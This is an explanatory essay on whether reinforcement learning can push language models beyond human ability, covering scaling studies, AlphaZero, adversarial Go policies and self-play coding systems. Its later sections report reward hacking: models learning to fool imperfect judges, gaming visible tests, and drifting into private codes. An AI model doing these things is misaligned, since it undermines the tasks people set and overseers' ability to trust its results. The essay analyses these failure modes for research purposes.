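In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning (RL) can teach models to combine skills, and that the combination is a new skill. After RL on combined problems in one task, their models could also combine skills in a second task, where they had learned only the separate skills. Yuan and colleagues report that next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

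Later experiments suggest that a model needs some exposure to combined skills before RL can improve its ability to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models worked on chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. If fine-tuning before RL had included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without any chains in the fine-tuning, RL produced no improvement, even though the models had mastered the individual problems. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that RL on separate skills was not enough to teach a model to combine them.

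Successes may be too rare at the start for RL to learn from. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct RL on chains of four string operations stayed below 3% accuracy even after 80 million tokens of training. A short period of supervised training on combinations brought accuracy to about 40% for one set of operations and 48% for another. RL then raised these to roughly 50% and 61%, with half the token budget.

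*Composition-RL* (2026) tried the idea on ordinary problems and somewhat larger models. It trained models on problems joined in pairs and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. A model with 30 billion weights reached 78%, compared with 58%.

Combining familiar steps is easier for these models than finding a new approach. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. What the model learned through RL carried over to longer lists of numbers and to unseen expression structures, though it remained weak on some of those structures.

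*OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on individual mathematical skills, limited gains on problems that combine skills, and accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects and could combine skills they had learned separately, but their scores stayed near zero on qualitatively different motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

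### What pretraining has to supply

Most of these disputes persist because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what was in a model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models, with 100 million weights, on artificial arithmetic stories. (Xiang Yue did not take part in the pass@k study above.) They controlled the number of operations in each story and gave credit only if every step was correct, so lucky answers with faulty steps did not count.

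Pretraining covered stories with 2 to 10 operations. RL then used stories from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems within the pretraining range, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when it used stories with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. These gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or too hard for the model.

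The same team varied how often pretraining included a second kind of story, with different characters and settings but the same arithmetic. When these stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, RL could not transfer the model's skill to them. At 1%, RL worked even on the hardest problems, and the pretraining examples needed to cover only the simplest problems, those with two operations.

I think this is the best available way to reconcile the results. Yue and colleagues mostly tested subjects that pretraining had covered heavily, where a base model given hundreds of attempts has little left to gain. Experiments that report new abilities tend to use tasks just outside that range. However, the models here are tiny and the stories are artificial, and the other experiments in this section use models with at most 32 billion weights, about a twentieth the size of R1-Zero.

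### Can reliability alone lead to superhuman results?

Suppose Yue and colleagues are right that RL only makes rare successes reliable, and a task has twenty independent steps, each of which the base model gets right half the time. The base model completes the task about once in a million attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is about 0.02%. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the whole task 82% of the time, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

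So a limit on single steps does not imply the same limit on long tasks. Once a model succeeds at twenty-step tasks, developers can train it on forty-step tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar approach: retest the pool of problems periodically and train on those the model has just become able to solve. The pass@k experiments mostly measure the effect of one round of training on a fixed set of problems, so they cannot rule out progress over many rounds. A system that reliably carried out thousands of familiar steps could well produce results that no human has achieved.

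The argument requires some things that the experiments suggest are hard to get. Someone or something must check the steps, or at least the final result, and errors in a real project are rarely independent. The model must also have some idea of how to combine steps, which RL failed to teach from scratch in *Select and Improve*. Losing coverage matters more here than on a benchmark, because the rare solutions lost in training may be needed in the next round.

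The hardest problems for reinforcement learning need a step the model never takes, because repetition cannot turn a success rate of zero into reliable success. The near-zero scores on new strategies in *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* suggest that such steps exist for small models. A later section covers new proofs by much larger models, which are a more direct test of whether such steps remain out of reach.

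## ScaleRL and what more training compute buys

Most of the experiments in the last section used short RL runs on small models. Reaching superintelligence this way also requires the gains to continue as developers spend more compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether they do. Their study, done mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). For comparison, DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU-hours on older chips to train R1-Zero.

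### An S-shaped curve

The team worked mainly with a model of 8 billion weights and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. It held back 1,000 of the problems as a test, and every 100 training steps the model attempted each of them 16 times. Apart from an erratic early phase, the average pass rate followed this curve:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and R_C is the pass rate at that point. R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

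Suppose R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The model can gain at most 0.4. After 10,000 hours it has gained half of that and scores 0.400. After 100,000 hours it has gained 0.4/1.1 and scores 0.564, and after a million hours it has gained 0.4/1.01 and scores 0.596. The first tenfold increase in compute raises the score by about 0.16 and the second by about 0.03. If B were 2, the model would already score 0.596 at 100,000 hours, and the second increase would add almost nothing.

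The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the first half, and the second half landed close to the extrapolation. A power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same data, it put the ceiling at 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%. The S-curve also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger Meta model. The team fitted it to 16,000 GPU-hours and followed the run to about 45,000.

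The test on the longest run was easier than it sounds, though. The fitted values (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909) imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. That left at most 3 percentage points to predict, and the team's margin of error for a ceiling is 2 points. A developer can apparently tell from half of such a run that the other half will add little. Predicting the end of a run from its steep early part would be more useful, but the test is weaker evidence that anyone can do that.

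### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues also used the curve to compare training methods. They looked for choices that raise A, not just ones that get the model to the same A sooner. They combined the best existing methods into a recipe called ScaleRL, then varied the scale of the run in several ways.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion weights | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
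| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batches 2.7 times as large | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches both raise the performance ceiling but slow progress toward it. At 10,000 hours, the standard run had made about 93% of its gain and the long-answer run about 44%, so a developer comparing them at that point would have picked the standard run, which had the lower ceiling. The larger model had by far the highest ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's final performance using a sixth of the RL compute. This fits DeepSeek's conclusion that further progress may need more powerful base models.

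Two details of the software had surprisingly large effects. The first was the numerical precision of the model's last layer. The chips that generate answers and the chips that update the weights run different programs, which give slightly different probabilities for the same token, and GRPO depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Calculating the last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The second was the clip function. A rule called CISPO, which caps a token's weight but never drops the token from the calculation, had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's clipping, which can drop tokens.

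The team classes the way rewards are averaged and normalised, and the order of the training problems, as mainly affecting speed, but the division between choices that affect speed and choices that affect the ceiling isn't clear-cut. Dropping problems that the model had already mastered raised the ceiling in one set of experiments. In the abstract, the team lists the scheduling of answer-writing and weight updates as affecting only speed, but in an appendix it describes this scheduling as one of the few choices that move the ceiling. When the team started from the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, every version reached about the same ceiling. Some methods seem to raise the ceiling only when the rest of the recipe is poor.

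A ceiling of 61% or 71% applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, not to RL in general, and these runs went through the same problems many times. The formula always includes a ceiling, so fitting it could not show that there isn't one. The study's main score came from problems of the same kind as the training set. AIME results usually followed the same trend, but in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while the main score was still rising.

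### The scaling laws of 2026

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how a developer should spend a fixed budget. They measured compute in attempts:

C = B_p × n × M

where B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates to the weights. A budget of 1,024,000 attempts, for example, could pay for 1,000 updates with 32 problems and 32 attempts at each, or for 125 updates with 256 attempts at each.

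In experiments totalling about 120,000 GPU-hours across three base models, the best number of attempts per problem (n) rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. With 32 problems per batch, raising n from 512 to 2,048 brought no improvement, and n levelled off earlier on hard problems. Cheng and colleagues expected n to level off because extra attempts at the same problems cannot replace new problems.

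Their results also bear on whether RL adds abilities. On easy problems, which the base model solved 30 to 60% of the time, more attempts mostly made the model more reliable. On hard problems, which it solved at most about 6% of the time, more attempts helped it find rare solutions and increased the number of problems it could solve at all. The same algorithm can therefore produce either result in the pass@k debate, depending on how hard the problems are.

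In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested RL without language models, using agents that learned two video games from scratch. The average game score was hard to predict because rewards in a game come in jumps. The team therefore compared every pair of agents on the same set of levels, counted which did better on each, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and this trend held for runs with up to 100 times as much compute as the smaller experiments.

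In Craftax, the harder of the two games, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means the better agent wins on about 78% of levels. Elo has no maximum, whereas a pass rate stops at 100%, so part of the flattening in ScaleRL's curves comes from the choice of measure. A model that has solved nearly all of one set of problems could still be getting better at harder ones. But even when measured in Elo, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute. Zheng and colleagues also found ranges in Craftax where the best model size shrank as compute grew, and they doubt that scaling laws exist for every RL environment.

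### RL compute against thinking time

For the largest models, much of the public evidence comes from a few charts by OpenAI. Toby Ord measured their slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). OpenAI's o1 announcement plotted accuracy on the AIME against RL compute and, in a second chart, against inference compute, each over about a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 33% to 66% with more RL compute and from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute.

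The RL line is about half as steep, so gaining the same 60 points takes four tenfold increases in compute instead of two. That means 10,000 times the RL compute to match 100 times the inference compute. By the same rule, ten times the RL compute has about the same effect as three times the inference compute (the square root of 10 is 3.2). Ord checked this against later models. A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute and matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens.

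The figure of 10,000 is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take a 4,300-fold increase, while the o3 chart implies about 7,400-fold. Small errors in reading a slope cause large errors in the multiple.

Ord's data on RL training also come from one company. He acknowledges that other developers often keep their training curves confidential, but argues that they would have pulled ahead if their methods scaled notably better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Its main objection is that a few points on a company's chart cannot support strong conclusions. It adds that better algorithms can change the slope. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If OpenAI's methods had improved by a factor of two, a 100-fold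 increase in RL compute would help as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. But nobody outside the company can check whether they did, and the ScaleRL comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3.

The exchange rate also leaves out part of what RL does. Ord and Epoch AI agree that much of RL's benefit comes from teaching a model to make good use of longer answers. In one of Ord's examples, a reasoning version of Anthropic's Claude used about 30 times as many tokens as the model it probably came from, and more of its improvement came from the extra length than from better performance at a fixed length. An older model might waste those extra tokens. Epoch AI points out that RL has also made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. Those tasks have no exchange rate, and a superintelligence would have to do many of them.

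### At most one bit per episode

Ord has a theoretical reason to expect poor returns, which he gives in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes, and one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

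H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a success rate of 50% this is exactly 1 bit, the maximum. At 1% it is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure tells it very little. At 99% it is the same 0.08 bits, which is awkward for developers who want to make a model that is already good extremely reliable.

Ord estimates that each token in pretraining provides at most 16 bits of information at the start, before the model has learned anything, and about 3 bits for most of the training. An RL episode of 10,000 tokens with a pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit in total, so pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token. For a long computer task with a million tokens per episode, the ratio is about 3 million.

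These are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord's essay acknowledges. A model may not absorb all the information in its pretraining text, and much of that text is of little use. A reward that gives partial credit can also carry more than one bit of information.

The argument does not by itself explain Ord's slopes. If RL always needed 30,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount, its curve on a logarithmic chart would sit further to the right but be just as steep. The curve would be shallower only if that multiple grew during training, which longer answers could cause. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. R1-Zero's answers did lengthen during training, so this may be part of the explanation.

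*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who at first agreed with Ord, tries to explain why RL often produces large gains in a few hundred steps, and sometimes in ten. It argues that the bits in RL are more relevant to the task. A reward indicates whether the model did the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern the exact wording of text, which hardly matters for the task and obscures the information that does.

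Comparing RL with another training method supports this explanation. Training a model to predict its own successful answers token by token gives it vastly more bits from the same material, but works less well than RL, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. The post calls its theory speculative, but it is hard to see how a simple count of bits could explain that result.

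The post also concedes a good deal to Ord. A few bits of task-relevant information are enough when the base model can almost do the task, but they could never teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore add "mid-training" before RL, in which the model learns by ordinary prediction from examples similar to the RL tasks until it succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative.

Ord and the post both expect RL to produce uneven abilities, very strong in the areas where developers trained the model and weaker elsewhere. Ord recalls that DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but that training a system on one game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. If that pattern holds for language models, a model's superhuman score in mathematics would be a poor guide to its abilities in other areas.

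### When RL stops being cheap

RL at first used only a tiny share of the compute that went into a model. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) had earlier put R1's at about 20%, but that was an outside estimate, and the 3.75% figure is better because it is based on DeepSeek's GPU-hours. For one Nvidia model with scores comparable to R1's, RL took less than 1% of the base model's pretraining compute, though the model had first learned from R1's worked answers.

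The compute used for RL soon grew. The tenfold jump from o1 to o3 came within four months. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining on Grok 4.

Epoch AI had forecast in May 2025 that such jumps would end within a year or so. Once RL uses a large share of all training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which was growing about fourfold a year. If RL started at 1% of the compute in the largest training runs and grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up in about ten months. Epoch AI also warned that suitable problems for RL might run out.

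Ord calculates how scaling up RL affects the total cost of training. If pretraining costs 1 unit and RL costs 0.01, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10, or about 9%. If RL already costs 1 unit, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times. After that, each tenfold increase in RL raises the total nearly tenfold. In November 2025, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to this point, with room for perhaps another 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

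Ord then estimates the RL compute needed for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that matching it would take 1,000 times the inference compute. Doubling those three tenfold increases to six gives 1,000,000 times the RL compute, which he reckons would take five years of the world's electricity. I would not put much weight on this number, because it relies on successive rough conversions. The change from 9% to 5.5 times is simple arithmetic and holds regardless of the RL curve's slope.

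If RL becomes too expensive to scale, developers can still let models think for longer, but the extra thinking costs money every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall 5 to 10 times a year. If they fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

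Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend may overstate the abilities of small models trained to copy larger ones, since these do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Falling prices also help most with abilities that already exist. The first system to do something new still costs full price, and the claim about superintelligence concerns new abilities. Compute may limit AI-run research in the same way, a question discussed later with the economic models.

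Models' continued improvement in 2026 is consistent with both forecasts. Epoch AI predicted slower growth in RL compute and only a possible slowdown in progress, and Ord had left room for one or two more large increases. OpenAI also held back some RL runs that summer over safety, so cost was not the only constraint. Better training can make a slowdown in compute harder to see. Epoch AI thought in February 2026 that RL had probably become considerably more efficient since o3, largely because of better and more varied tasks. The levelling off that Cheng and colleagues measured with a fixed set of problems also suggests that new tasks may now help more than extra compute on old ones.

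## From AlphaZero to Self-play SWE-RL, systems that set their own tasks

Self-play is one way to get a steady supply of new training problems. Its best-known success is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go.

### How AlphaZero learned

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and no human games to learn from. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a number v that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's weights start out random, so the moves in the first games make no sense.

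Before each move, the program runs a search that simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that lead to promising positions and that have rarely been tried so far. The search then produces new move probabilities, π, based on how often it tried each move. Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 40%, but A turns out to lose a piece a few moves later, so 75 of 100 simulations go through B. The search now gives B 75%, a better-informed estimate than the network's original 40%.

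When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in the predicted result. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search's π, and the last term keeps the weights from growing too large. The network therefore learns to choose, without searching, the moves it previously found only by searching. The next search starts from this better network and finds even better moves.

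AlphaZero's search can reveal that a move the network rated poorly is good, and GRPO has no equivalent. AlphaZero also got a training target at every move, whereas R1-Zero got a single reward for thousands of tokens.

DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the shogi champion Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained version won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, and lost only eight to Elmo. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

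AlphaZero had three advantages that most other work lacks. The rules were exact, so it could simulate any continuation without error. The reward was also exact, because the rules determine who has won. Its opponent was always at its own level, so the games never became hopeless or trivial. Formal mathematics also has exact rules and an exact reward, so a later section returns to it with DeepMind's AlphaProof.

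The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network was narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Superhuman programs that lose to bad players

In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how close real programs come to this ideal. They trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero.

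The adversary, trained with less than 14% as much compute as KataGo, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, it lost 72% of the games. Human experts learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

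The weakness was hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied a version of KataGo that had trained on examples of the attack. It never lost to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 92% of games. They also put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of that program's compute, then beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either.

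Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. They did not test this directly, but if they are right, AlphaZero's ideal opponent also left some of its mistakes hidden. A system that sets its own tasks could become superhuman on average and still have simple flaws that its training never reveals.

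### Planting and repairing bugs

Software has no natural opponent, so *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model against itself. In this project, led by researchers at Meta, the same model plants a bug in a real code base and then tries to repair it.

As the bug-planter, the model receives a code repository that is ready to run, but no list of known bugs and no instructions for running the tests. It has to work out how to test the code. It then submits a change that breaks the code, a script that runs the tests, and a second change that deletes or weakens some of the tests so that the bug goes unnoticed. Software runs a series of checks on the submission, including these:

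- The chosen tests pass on the original code.
- Enough of those tests fail once the bug is in place.
- Weakening the tests hides at least some of the failures.
- Every file in the bug matters. The software restores one broken file at a time, and at least one failing test must then pass.

The same model, with a different prompt, then acts as the solver. It receives the broken code and the tests that the planter removed, and must make the code pass. Before the solver starts, the software wipes the repository's version history, which contains the correct code. Before scoring a repair, it restores the original test files so the solver can't pass by editing them. When a repair fails, the half-fixed code becomes a new "higher-order" bug for the solver to attempt.

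The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The planter's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of repair attempts (typically eight) that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The planter earns a reward of 0.55 for a bug that the solver fixes in two of eight attempts (s = 0.25), but only 0.10 for one that it fixes in four (s = 0.5). The planter does best with bugs that are hard but possible to fix, for the same reasons that difficulty mattered in R1-Zero.

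It might seem that the planter should aim for a solve rate barely above zero, but eight attempts cannot distinguish such a bug from an impossible one. If the true chance of a repair is p, the planter's average reward for a valid bug works out as

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.01, about 92% of groups contain no successful repair, and the average reward is −0.68. The average reward peaks at 0.37 when p is about 0.26, close to Wei and colleagues' figure of around 0.2.

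### What the bug game achieved

Wei and colleagues started from a version of Code World Model, a Meta model with 32 billion weights, saved before its own RL training. After 150 training steps of self-play, its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (about 52 more problems solved out of 500) and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems (about 57 more out of 731). The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is around 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

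On both benchmarks, self-play stayed ahead of ordinary RL on human data throughout training. The RL baseline used the same starting model, repositories and training settings, but it also received issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The benchmarks describe problems in English, and the self-play solver had never seen such descriptions in training, so it had learned something more general than how to win the bug game.

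People still contributed a great deal. They wrote the repositories, much of the text and code in the model's earlier training, and detailed prompts that took the planter step by step through making a bug. The prompts were important because when they simply asked for bugs, the planter settled into trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned less from them. Telling the planter to remove large pieces of code worked better. The best results came from mixing these removals with changes that undid old bug fixes from the repository's history.

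Other experiments trained only one part of the system. Training only the planter made the model worse at fixing bugs. Training only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, worked less well than training both. New bugs, made by the model as it changes, therefore seem to help.

However, the results were almost the same when the team ignored the solve rate and rewarded the planter only for passing the checks. Wei and colleagues think that the solve rate is too noisy for the planter to learn much from it, and that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste compute without harming the solver. The result weakens the comparison with AlphaZero, whose opponent automatically gets stronger. In Self-play SWE-RL, the human-written prompts may control difficulty as much as the competition between planter and solver does.

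The experiment also ended early because training became unstable and the model began producing gibberish. The gain of 10 points over 150 steps shows that self-play can improve a software model, but it doesn't show that the improvement would continue, which is what matters most for superintelligence.

### Why a better bug-planter could stop the learning

Even if the instability were fixed, more self-play might not improve the solver. Wei and colleagues argue that, unlike in chess, where a stronger opponent forces better play, a sufficiently clever planter in the bug game can collect its best possible reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

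For example, the planter could add code that fails at random, at exactly the rate that earns it the most reward, and then scramble the whole code base so that the solver cannot find the fault and has no way to improve. Stricter checks might rule out one version of this trick, but a planter that can write any program has many others.

A planter could cause the same problem with a simpler strategy, by specialising in one kind of task. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the planter can keep adding digits as the solver improves, which holds the solve rate at the level the planter is rewarded for. Judged by the solve rate, training would seem to be going well even though the model was learning nothing outside multiplication.

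They advise keeping the planter from becoming too good at its game by having it stay close to its original instructions and draw on large amounts of varied, real code. This is sensible, but it gives up part of AlphaZero's appeal, since exploiting the rules as fully as possible could only make AlphaZero a better player.

### Absolute Zero and outside material

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) went further and used no outside problems or code repositories. A language model writes small Python programs and then answers questions about them. For example, a program that sorts a list and drops the smallest number turns the input [3, 1, 2] into the output [2, 3]. The system can hide the program, the input or the output, and the model has to work out the missing part from the other two. The system then checks the answer by running Python.

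The model's reward for writing a problem is one minus its solve rate on that problem, or zero if it always or never solves it. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for problems the model rarely solves.

Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. Two 7-billion-weight models also improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics after training only on their own coding problems. Both were Qwen models, whose mathematics scores can rise even with random rewards, so part of the gain may come from bringing out existing abilities. The team also raised a safety concern because a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

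Wei and colleagues object that this kind of self-play cannot add knowledge beyond what the model already has and the fixed rules of its environment. They argue that a person with only a Python interpreter to learn from might master every detail of the language but would never discover how real software projects work, because Python's rules don't determine that.

The objection is more convincing about facts than about skills. The rules of chess implied everything AlphaZero learned about the game, and it still learned to play better than any human. A system could likewise become much better at reasoning about programs without any outside material. But science and engineering depend on facts that no set of rules implies, and a model needs documents, experiments or some other contact with the world to learn them. SPICE, a 2025 system, is a compromise in which a model writes problems from a collection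 of documents. Wei and colleagues report that it outperformed self-play without documents.

### Rewards where no exact check exists

Python can check a program's output, but no software can test whether an essay is insightful. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by what people still have to supply during training.

| Level | What people still supply | Example |
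| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | An answer, test or judgement for each task | R1-Zero's answer keys |
| L1 | Standards that a reusable judge applies to many tasks | Reward models and rubrics |
| L2 | Most tasks and environments, but not the scoring | Majority votes among a model's answers |
| L3 | Broad goals, limits and starting material | Systems that generate tasks and environments |
| L4 | Overall intent, safety limits and independent oversight | An ideal that existing systems reach only in part |

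R1-Zero is at the lowest level despite its automatic scoring, because every question needed its own answer key. Absolute Zero is at a much higher level, but people still supplied the Python environment. The levels describe how much people have to do, so a system at L3 isn't necessarily more capable or reliable than one at L0.

At L1, developers often use a language model as the judge. The judge may award points using a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. Some systems write a new rubric for every question from an expert's answer, and others revise their rubrics during training. A judge can also look at evidence other than the model's own account. ZeroGUI, which trains models to operate computer programs, gives its judge screenshots but not the model's claim to have succeeded. It counts an attempt as successful only if repeated judgements all agree that it was.

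Other methods don't use a separate judge. A model can grade its own answers and train on the ones it prefers, or it can treat its most common answer as correct. Shao and colleagues tried the second method, among others, on Qwen. If 40% of a model's answers are right but 45% share the same mistake, this method rewards the mistake. Yang and colleagues describe evidence that long training on majority votes can make the reward stop tracking accuracy, until the model gives stock answers or collapses. Rewarding a model for its own confidence often makes performance rise and then fall in a similar way.

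### Learning to satisfy the judge

Reward hacking, which DeepSeek ran into with R1, requires no intention to cheat. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and fooling an imperfect judge can be easier than getting better at the task.

If a model solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. If the judge also accepts 60% of wrong answers written in a certain confident style, adopting that style raises the average reward to 0.63. Learning to solve the problem half the time without the style, a fivefold improvement in skill, would raise it only to 0.475. Developers who had tested the judge on ordinary answers would have thought it quite accurate.

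Real judges have weaknesses of this kind. According to Yang and colleagues, some have rewarded answers that contained only punctuation or a generic opening phrase. Judges also tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model. A model trained against a judge that has no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate. Those answers can also fool judges from other model families, so adding a second judge isn't a complete defence.

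Wrongly accepting bad answers is more harmful than wrongly rejecting good ones, because it can give the model a pattern to exploit, while wrong rejections tend to slow learning. A model can also exploit checks that look exact but are incomplete. In Self-play SWE-RL, the solver sees the tests it has to pass, so it could write code that passes them and does little else. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they recommend hiding some tests in future.

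The risk grows when the judge learns along with the model. In the SPELL system, a verifier trained only on its own majority votes could drift until it marked every answer correct. The developers limited this drift by comparing the verifier's judgments with exact checks where these were available. This is probably the most practical safeguard at present, but it requires some questions with known answers, and a judge that is reliable on those may not be reliable on harder, open-ended work. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that models training on their own feedback may level off below models with a perfect source of feedback.

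### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "Era of Experience". As Yang and colleagues summarize it, AI systems will increasingly improve through their own experience, and sustained interaction can keep adding to their abilities. The case for this is strongest where humans can no longer provide enough supervision. People cannot read millions of long solutions, and once a model works beyond expert level, even experts may need AI help to spot its mistakes.

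AlphaZero is the best evidence for this view, but it learned from unusually fast and clear feedback. A program can play thousands of games in the time a person takes to play one, and every game has a definite result. The bug game comes fairly close, since its prompts require the tests to run in under 90 seconds. Wei and colleagues contrast this with large software projects, which take months and involve thousands of connected decisions. Running these projects in parallel would allow more attempts without shortening the wait for each result.

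Another objection is that self-play without human data might not produce a system that cooperates well with humans. Wei and colleagues argue this using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The optimal reply is to accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers they find unfair. Wei and colleagues also expect the system's language to drift, because two copies of a model can develop a private code that serves them better than English. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, which on this argument a system would have to learn partly from people.

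## DiscoRL and AI agents that do machine-learning research

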